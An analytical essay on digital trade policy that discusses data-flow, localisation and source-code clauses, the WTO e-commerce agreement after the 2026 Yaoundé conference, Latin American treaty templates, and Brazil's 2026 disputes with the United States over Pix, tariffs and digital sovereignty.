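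Maciel sees some policy space reopening, because the United States and the EU now openly use industrial policies that trade agreements had seemed to rule out. In her slides for *Shaping the Global Data Economy*, she suggests that countries with large markets might bring back performance requirements. Smaller countries may have to rely on cooperation with other developing countries or on joint public and private innovation.

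Economic security adds another difficulty, as large economies turn to neo-mercantilism and restrict data to stay ahead of their rivals. In 2023 the United States withdrew its support for WTO proposals on data flows and localisation, saying it needed room to set its own policy at home. A US rule in force since April 2025 prohibits certain transactions that would give "countries of concern" access to large amounts of sensitive personal data. Yet Rangel and colleagues point out that recent US agreements with Malaysia and Cambodia require those two countries, but not the United States, to allow free data flows. Developing countries also risk alarming a powerful ally when they choose a foreign technology or partner.

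### The case for free data flows

Supporters of free data flows say that they lower costs, especially for small companies, which lack the legal teams to deal with different rules in each country. Several experts made this point in a 2021 discussion, which the Center for Global Development summarised in *Do Evolving Digital Trade Rules Create an Uneven Playing Field?* One participant said that most local companies oppose data localisation because it keeps them from using better and more secure foreign cloud services. Eduardo Bertoni, a former head of Argentina's data protection authority, expected free flows to help development but had not yet seen an empirical study confirming this.

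The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and the WTO have since published estimates. They used a business questionnaire and the WTO's Global Trade Model, according to *Data flow data storage prohibitions could have sizeable impact on global GDP* (2025), a commentary by ITIF, a US think tank that favours free data flows. The OECD's *Economic implications of data regulation* gives the results for two of the scenarios below, and Oxford Economics' *How to regulate cross border data without creating barriers to growth* gives the result for a complete ban.

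| If all economies | Global GDP | Global exports |
|---|---|---|
| banned data from crossing borders | falls by 4.5% | fall by 8.5% |
| removed all rules on data flows | falls by nearly 1% | fall by just over 2% |
| allowed open flows with safeguards | rises by 1.77% | rise by 3.6% |

Removing all data rules would cut trade costs but reduce trust enough to lower output. Open data flows with safeguards would help poorer countries most, raising GDP in low- and lower-middle-income economies by over 4%. Oxford Economics says removing localisation measures would also bring larger gains to low-income economies.

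These estimates are good evidence against broad localisation but weaker evidence for a particular treaty clause, because they compare national regulations and assume that every economy changes its rules at once. A small country that acted alone could not expect to gain 4%. GDP figures also do not show which companies would earn the profits from data, which is Maciel's main concern. She cites the same estimates to support a balance between openness and safeguards.

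### The case against strict clauses

Rangel and colleagues argue that strict clauses threaten the safeguards. About 75% of countries attach some conditions to data transfers abroad. Under the USMCA model, such conditions violate the data-flow clause unless an exception covers them. Even a mild measure can violate a localisation ban. Sweden, for example, requires companies to store a copy of their accounting data locally but lets them keep other copies abroad. Rangel and colleagues write that most localisation clauses would forbid this requirement.

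Kenya faced a similar conflict in its trade talks with the United States. Kenya's privacy law requires proof of adequate protection before personal data leaves the country. Melissa Omino of Strathmore University said at the Center for Global Development discussion that US negotiating aims would prevent Kenya from enforcing this requirement. She added that more data leaves Kenya than enters it, so free data flows would probably benefit US companies more than Kenyan ones.

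Rangel and colleagues report that governments have successfully invoked the WTO's general exceptions in only two of 48 attempts since 1995. The count comes from Rangel's earlier work for the campaign group Public Citizen and covers many kinds of policy, so it does not show how a tribunal would treat a privacy law under a data-flow clause. It may also exaggerate the risk to an ordinary privacy law, because governments tend to bring cases they expect to win.

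Maciel agrees that the exceptions are hard to use but gives a different reason. Rangel and colleagues emphasise the requirement to prove that a measure is necessary, whereas Maciel writes that governments often pass this test and then fail to show that they applied the measure without arbitrary discrimination or disguised protection. If she is right, removing the necessity test would not be enough. The EU–New Zealand agreement drops that test for privacy but still forbids arbitrary discrimination.

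The authors are less convincing when they play down the number of data restrictions. They note that ITIF counted 144 data restrictions worldwide in 2021, while another database recorded 769 potentially restrictive measures on iron and steel between 2009 and 2021, and steel exports still grew. But the number of measures is a poor guide to how much each one costs.

### Maciel's proposals

Maciel proposes that developing countries negotiate exceptions for particular sectors or clauses, with development as an explicit aim. For example, an exception might let a government require foreign companies that use its hospitals' data to share their findings with local researchers. She rejects the "unrealistic binary choice" between free data flows and forced localisation.

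Maciel does not provide model wording for a development exception, and drafting one would be difficult. A measure that helps local firms can easily look like the disguised protection that existing exceptions forbid, so the new exception would have to state how far a government may favour its own firms.

Maciel also wants officials responsible for trade, investment, industry and competition to work together. Before negotiating, they should examine each sector and identify the stage of the value chain where their country could realistically earn more. A country without reliable electricity might do better to train data analysts than to pay for data centres.

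Competition policy can address companies' control over data more directly than localisation does. A government can make it easier for customers to take their data to a rival, or require companies to share some of it. The EU's Data Act requires some sharing. But if a small country imposed similar duties, companies could threaten to leave, as in the constructed example.

### The WTO agreement after the 2026 conference

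The Joint Initiative finished the text of its Agreement on Electronic Commerce in 2024 without rules on data flows or localisation. Participants disagreed about both, and the United States had withdrawn its support for such rules. The agreement requires parties to protect personal data by law but lets them choose what kind of law. It also covers matters such as electronic contracts and paperless customs procedures, and bans customs duties on electronic transmissions between its parties.

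WTO members have not reached the consensus needed to add the E-Commerce Agreement to the organisation's rules. So on 28 March 2026, at the ministerial conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon, 66 members adopted interim arrangements to apply it among themselves, according to DFAT's *Adoption of the WTO Agreement on E-Commerce with interim arrangements*, a joint statement by Australia, Japan and Singapore. The United States was not among them (Kanth (2026), in *MC14*). By June there were 67 participants, according to the WTO's *Members discuss preparations to bring E-Commerce Agreement into force by mid-2027*. The agreement takes effect once 45 of them have formally accepted it, which the conveners hope will happen by mid-2027. Switzerland is consulting the public until 28 January 2027 (Ziegler (2026), in *WTO*).

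The legal status of the e-commerce agreement remains in dispute. At a WTO meeting in July, the United States, Brazil, India and Pakistan questioned whether it belongs in the WTO at all, according to *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal*, a 2026 post on the Trade β Blog. Pakistan accepted the substance of the agreement but objected to the use of WTO staff and institutions without the members' consent. In October the United States argued that the WTO's director-general had no authority to receive countries' acceptances, and the EU disagreed (Trade β Blog, *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is ‘overloaded’*, 2026).

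WTO members at the Yaoundé conference also failed to extend a wider, 28-year-old ban on e-commerce duties. Brazil and Turkey blocked the extension, and 23 countries, including the United States, agreed not to charge each other the duties (Reuters' *Group of WTO states agrees not to impose e-commerce duties* (2026)). The wider ban was still not in force after the October meeting, according to Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*. Other WTO members therefore regain some policy space, unless another agreement forbids them to charge the duties.

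The conveners' joint statement cites a projection that the agreement would add $8.7 trillion to global GDP by 2040 if every WTO member applied it, with poorer economies gaining most. The agreement has no data-flow clause, so the projection cannot support the case for one. If it is even roughly right, poorer countries could gain substantially from common digital trade rules without giving up control over data transfers. The parties can later negotiate on subjects the agreement leaves out. For now, governments that want binding data-flow rules have to seek them in other agreements, such as those the United States made with Malaysia and Cambodia.

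## What Brazil and Latin America stand to gain or lose

Latin American governments have been among the most active in negotiating digital trade rules. They had concluded 53% of all preferential trade agreements with provisions on e-commerce and data flows, according to a 2021 count cited by Morosini and two colleagues. Slightly more than half of those agreements were with other developing countries, mostly in the same region. Yet Morosini and colleagues found in 2024 that Latin America has no model of its own. Its governments usually accept rules written by a larger partner, then repeat them in agreements with each other.

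The authors suggest two reasons. Countries without a mature digital industry have few local firms to tell trade negotiators what to protect, and some governments lack specialists who could design a different policy. The region imports most of its technology, and even its successful platforms tend to handle data the way the large US companies do.

### Three models

The United States, the European Union and China each offer a model that Latin American governments could copy.

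| | United States | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main aim | Open markets for its technology companies | Privacy and protection of personal data | National security and the growth of Chinese companies |
| Data crossing borders | Free flow, no localisation | Free flow inside the EU, conditions on personal data leaving it | No binding promise of free flow |
| Main channel of influence | Trade agreements | Privacy law that other countries imitate | Infrastructure projects and non-binding memoranda |
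| Effect on Latin American treaties | Strong | Limited | Limited |

All three models are changing. In 2023, the US government dropped its support for WTO proposals on data flows and source code. In a Spanish-language update of the paper in *Navegando la brecha digital*, Morosini, Tasquetto and Maciel (2026) report that technology business groups are pressing the second Trump administration to return to the old position. The administration has so far concentrated on opposing digital services taxes and seeking a permanent ban on e-commerce duties. China has loosened some of its data controls and applied to join the CPTPP.

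The authors recommend an alliance with the EU to obtain an explicit data-protection exception in negotiations on data flows, since many Latin American privacy laws already follow the European one. But the EU's own agreement with Mercosur, the trade bloc that includes Brazil, defines computer services very broadly. The authors warn that this would give European infrastructure companies almost unrestricted access and make it harder for local competitors to grow.

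### How the CPTPP template spread

Chile, Mexico and Peru joined the CPTPP to increase exports, attract foreign investment and play a larger part in international supply chains. They then used its digital chapter as a starting point in talks with their neighbours.

The template also spread through earlier trade agreements among Latin American countries. The Pacific Alliance (Chile, Colombia, Mexico and Peru) negotiated an e-commerce chapter alongside the original Trans-Pacific Partnership, before the United States withdrew. Chile included similar chapters in agreements with Uruguay in 2016, Argentina in 2017, Brazil in 2018 and Paraguay in 2020.

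Mercosur signed its own e-commerce agreement in 2021. Brazil's foreign ministry called it the country's most ambitious agreement in this field, and Morosini and colleagues see the CPTPP's influence in its structure. They describe a liberal turn in Brazilian trade policy under Presidents Michel Temer and Jair Bolsonaro, which, according to the 2026 update, slowed after Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva returned to office in 2023. But Mercosur did not copy the CPTPP in full. The comparison by Rangel and colleagues showed that Mercosur's agreement bans localisation requirements but not every limit on data flows.

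Chile is a partial exception to the finding that the region only copies rules. It wrote the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement (DEPA) with Singapore and New Zealand, and all three signed it in 2020. DEPA was the first trade agreement entirely about the digital economy, and it includes cooperation on the safe and responsible use of AI. Chile later repeated parts of it in its agreement with Paraguay. A small Latin American country can evidently help write new rules, although Chile did so as one of the region's most open economies.

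### Is the template a development trap?

The authors ask whether adopting the template could lead to a "development trap" and answer cautiously. A country that adopts it before having much of a digital industry gives up some of the policies that might help build one. It may then keep importing technology and exporting data, leaving its firms with little data of their own to work with.

This is a plausible risk, but the paper does not test it. The paper shows that treaties across the region resemble each other, without comparing how digital firms have fared in countries that signed strict rules early, such as Chile and Peru, and in countries that held back. The regional figures do not settle the question either. Brazil, Mexico and Argentina account for about 70% of the region's e-commerce by value, and only Mexico is in the CPTPP. Market size probably explains more of that share than treaties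 do.

Signing can also bring benefits. Common rules reduce costs for exporters, and Mexico recently became the United States' main trading partner, partly because US policy encouraged production closer to home. The authors accept that some countries may gain this way. But they worry that protectionist interests could expand the list of "essential" goods that the United States wants from nearby countries, and that countries outside US political alliances would lose access to technology.

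### Advice for countries with and without commitments

How much freedom a government still has depends on what it has signed. At the time of the 2024 paper, the region looked roughly like this:

- Chile, Colombia, Mexico, Peru and most of Central America had several agreements with e-commerce chapters, many of them with developed countries.
- Brazil, Argentina, Paraguay and Uruguay had resisted such rules at first and had since accepted them mainly in agreements with their neighbours.
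- Bolivia, Cuba and Venezuela had no trade agreement that specifically addressed e-commerce.

The advice for countries without CPTPP-style commitments is not to make them. Countries already bound would often lose too much by leaving, so the advice for them is to use current and future negotiations to add binding provisions on development. Both apply to Brazil, which has obligations to Chile and its Mercosur partners but is not in the CPTPP and can still refuse strict rules in talks with larger economies.

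In 2024, most Latin American countries had no binding commitments to the United States or China on data flows, localisation or source code, but that freedom may not last. In their update, Morosini and colleagues identify a new risk in the bilateral agreements that the United States negotiated during 2025, especially with Asian and Latin American countries.

Few trade agreements include the provisions the authors want to add. Only five of 379 agreements in one survey dealt with digital inclusion, such as digital skills and internet access for remote communities. Only 57 had provisions to support smaller companies in digital trade, though such companies make up 99.5% of Latin American firms and provide 61% of formal jobs. DEPA is again an exception. It obliges its members to cooperate in helping these companies obtain credit, compete for public contracts and comply with regulations. The authors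 also want competition rules that benefit small firms, and measurable targets for the assistance that richer countries promise.

### Nigeria's data-flow proposal

The boldest provision they discuss is Nigeria's proposal, in the WTO's Joint Initiative on e-commerce, to let developing countries regulate cross-border data flows in any way they considered appropriate. Unlike the usual exceptions, it would have let a government restrict data to build up its own industry. The exception was self-judging, meaning each government would decide for itself whether its measure qualified.

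A self-judging exception would have given Brazil a much stronger defence in a past WTO dispute over its tax incentives for locally made technology. Brazil argued that the incentives promoted digital inclusion and so protected public morals. The panel accepted that digital inclusion could count as a matter of public morals, but found that the programme failed the necessity test.

Other countries would have had little reason to accept Nigeria's text. A government that may exempt itself whenever it likes has not promised much, and its trading partners would probably offer less in return. Negotiators never settled the question, because the talks on data flows stalled. The authors reach a more modest conclusion, advising developing countries to put less effort into exemptions and more into working out what training and technical help they need. Brazil was among the countries proposing strict data-flow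 rules in trade negotiations, so Nigeria could not count on every large developing country for support.

The authors recommend permanent working groups on data within existing regional organisations. These would bring together trade, human rights and development officials, and might give the region its own position before the next negotiation starts.

### Source-code clauses and the inspection of AI

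A source-code clause stops a government from demanding access to source code, the instructions programmers write, as a condition for selling or using foreign software in its market. Companies want such clauses because officials could leak their trade secrets or pass them to local rivals. Brazilian software exporters would get the same protection abroad.

The USMCA extends the ban to algorithms expressed in the code. An algorithm is a procedure, such as the steps a bank's software follows to score a loan applicant. A regulator who wants to know why the software rejects people from certain neighbourhoods may not need the whole program, but does need to understand those steps.

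Under an exception to the USMCA ban, a regulator or court may demand the code or algorithm for a specific investigation, inspection or legal case, as long as it guards against unauthorised disclosure. An authority that receives a complaint about the bank can therefore act. It would be harder to justify under this exception a rule that every developer must hand over its code before release, or that trade unions and independent researchers may examine it.

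Critics consider such exceptions too narrow. Data Privacy Brasil's *The intersection between AI regulation in the South and digital trade clauses* reports that Deborah James of the Center for Economic and Policy Research criticized them at a 2023 WTO event. She said that they help regulators and courts mainly after the fact, leave out many social harms and cover only known risks.

Sofía Scasserra of the Transnational Institute gave the same audience an example from Buenos Aires. The delivery company Rappi assigned jobs only to riders who were moving, so they rode around all day, burning fuel and risking accidents. Rappi changed the algorithm after the riders protested. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Unveiling Trade Secrets*, Scasserra argued that the state could have prevented the harm by asking for an explanation first. The example supports inspecting algorithms early, but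 it also shows that people can discover a harmful rule by watching what a system does, without seeing its code.

Mariana Rielli, a director of Data Privacy Brasil, told the panel that Brazil's AI bill combined enforcement after harm with duties that apply beforehand, including transparency and impact assessments. The bill would give people rights in relation to AI systems and adjust some duties to the level of risk. The Senate approved it in December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies.

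Data Privacy Brasil warned that a trade agreement with a source-code clause could prevent Brazil from fully applying such a law. Rielli acknowledged that accountability does not always require access to code, but she feared that broad clauses might even cover the interfaces through which programs exchange data. In 2023 Brazil was not part of any large regional agreement with a source-code clause, but pressure to join one was growing.

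The conflict is possible but not inevitable, because an impact assessment can describe a system's purpose, training data and test results without revealing its code. Modern AI systems also depend heavily on model weights, and it is unclear whether weights count as an "algorithm" under the USMCA. If Brazil negotiates such a clause, it could protect its AI law by excluding weights and stating that regulators may inspect a system before release.

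### The lawsuit against Alexandre de Moraes

Brazil's disputes with the United States also test Maciel's distinction between an attack on state sovereignty and dependence on foreign technology. She discusses a lawsuit filed in Florida by the video platform Rumble and Trump Media, which owns the social network Truth Social, against Alexandre de Moraes, a justice of Brazil's Supreme Court. The companies challenged his orders to suspend accounts that Maciel says were linked to disinformation campaigns in Brazil.

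Maciel sees the case as part of a US effort to set free speech standards for the rest of the world. She therefore considers it an attack on Brazil's sovereignty, regardless of how much foreign technology the country uses.

Her example is strongest where the orders concern what people can see in Brazil. If an order also removes an account for viewers in the United States, Brazil is applying its law abroad too, and the US court has a reason to consider the matter. The plaintiffs are also private companies, so their lawsuit does not by itself show that the US government is trying to impose its law, though a ruling in their favour might have that effect.

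### The US trade case over Pix

The second dispute began a few months after Maciel's essay, so applying her distinction to it tests her idea rather than reporting her opinion. In 2025 the US Trade Representative opened an investigation of Brazil under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows the United States to retaliate against trade practices it considers unfair. The US complaint covered Pix, a public instant-payment system that has been displacing credit cards, and the regulation of online platforms (Dias, 2026, *Brazil's Presidential Candidates Give Digital Sovereignty Many Meanings*). The investigation also covered deforestation, corruption, intellectual property, tariffs and access to Brazil's ethanol market (Ward, 2026, *US finalizes tariff hike on Brazilian imports, exempts notable products*).

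On 15 July 2026 the United States announced 25% tariffs on certain Brazilian goods, effective a week later. It exempted coffee, beef and some orange products. Earlier 50% tariffs had ended in February, when the US Supreme Court ruled that the administration could not use emergency powers to impose them (Xinhua, *U.S. unveils 25 pct tariffs on certain goods from Brazil*, 2026). The US Trade Representative said the new tariffs would let American workers and businesses compete on equal terms.

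Pix raises a real trade question because Brazil's central bank both runs it and regulates the companies that compete with it, so the bank could favour its own system. But the tariffs fall on unrelated exports and are meant to make Brazil change its domestic policies. This resembles the outside interference that Maciel puts in her first category. It differs from the Moraes lawsuit in that no US authority is claiming that US law applies in Brazil, and Brazil may keep its rules if it accepts the tariffs.

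The case does not fit her second category either. Pix reduced Brazil's dependence on foreign payment companies, and its success became one of the reasons for US pressure. The United States used Brazil's need for export markets as leverage, and domestic technology would not remove that need. Maciel's distinction would be more useful if it had a separate category for economic coercion, since a country's exporters may remain vulnerable even when its technology is independent.

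On 26 November 2026, Radar Digital's *US proposes new tariffs and Brazil denounces pressure over Pix* reported that the US had proposed a 10% tariff on Brazilian aircraft and new charges on sugar. The Brazilian government accused the US of trying to force changes to Pix and digital trade rules, and was considering countermeasures.

### How dependent is Brazil?

Brazil can resist such pressure better than most of the Global South because it has a large home market, a working public payment system and state-owned technology companies. At the August 2026 panel on data, Cristiane Rauen of Brazil's development ministry said that the country had 554 data centres and that 90% of the population had internet access. A small, poor country with few exports and little infrastructure could not expect to resist for as long, so Brazil's experience is not a reliable guide to what such countries can do.

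Brazil depends on foreign companies for much of its computing. Its government says 60% of the country's data is stored abroad, and the government has relied heavily on large technology companies even for its "sovereign cloud", as Dias reports. Rauen said 86% of Brazil's industrial data goes unused in the country, compared with 70% globally. Building more data centres would not by itself put that data to use.

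Lula nevertheless presented data centres as a matter of sovereignty when he signed the ReData law, which gives them tax incentives, on 15 September 2026. Civil-society groups, academics and affected communities criticised the lack of consultation and the weak social and environmental safeguards. At the panel a month earlier, Maciel had applied her doubts about local storage to Brazil. She called for an industrial policy that distinguishes foreign data centres from domestic ones and public from private, alongside a bill on competition in digital markets (Data Privacy Brasil). Without those distinctions, public money could go to the foreign companies on which Brazil already depends.

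At the same event, Jamila Venturini of the digital rights organisation Derechos Digitales went further, saying that Latin American social movements have used "sovereignty" since the 1990s to mean that peoples should decide their own policies and ways of producing. For her, that includes deciding whether to adopt AI at all. She argued that large data centres do not provide this sovereignty because they damage the places where they are built and do not reduce dependence.

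### Sovereignty in the 2026 election

All five leading candidates in Brazil's presidential election promised to defend sovereignty. Lula's programme called for computing infrastructure run by Brazilian institutions, democratic regulation of platforms and AI, and a leading role for Brazil in setting international rules. His main rival, Flávio Bolsonaro, the former president's son, used the word to mean a country's ability to run its own affairs, pass its own laws and look after its territory. He promised lighter regulation and the repeal of many platform rules, and told a US audience that Brazil could end American dependence on China for critical minerals.

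Dias thinks Bolsonaro's proposals contradict his language because they align closely with US interests. Under Maciel's definition, an autonomous country may choose a close alliance if it does so freely and can reverse the choice later, so the proposals don't necessarily contradict his language. The US tariffs made it harder to tell a free choice from a response to pressure. Many Brazilians blamed Bolsonaro for the tariffs, while US Secretary of State Marco Rubio blamed Lula for putting "his own ego ahead of making a deal".

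Maciel had warned that officials could appropriate the word "sovereignty" because it is so easy to rally around. The campaign supports her view that the word is easy to rally around, since candidates used it to justify both regulating and deregulating platforms. The campaign also helps to explain a difference between her two texts. In 2024 she and her co-authors endorsed a definition under which "any entity (not only state)" could be digitally sovereign if it understood technology and used it for its own benefit. Her 2025 essay excludes companies, which makes it harder for a firm to present its own interests as the nation's.

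Lula won the run-off on 25 October 2026 with 51.79% of the valid votes. In his victory speech, he said that Brazil had defeated foreign interference through digital platforms and needed stronger digital regulation (Xinhua, *Lula declares victory in Brazil's presidential runoff; Flavio Bolsonaro refuses to concede*, 2026). Flavio Bolsonaro refused to concede and asked for the result to be annulled, after disorder at some polling places where officials had extended voting at the last minute (PBS News, *Incumbent Lula is declared winner of Brazil's election as Bolsonaro rejects results*, 2026). Lula begins his new term on 5 January 2027 and will need the support of a conservative Congress to pass any new digital laws.
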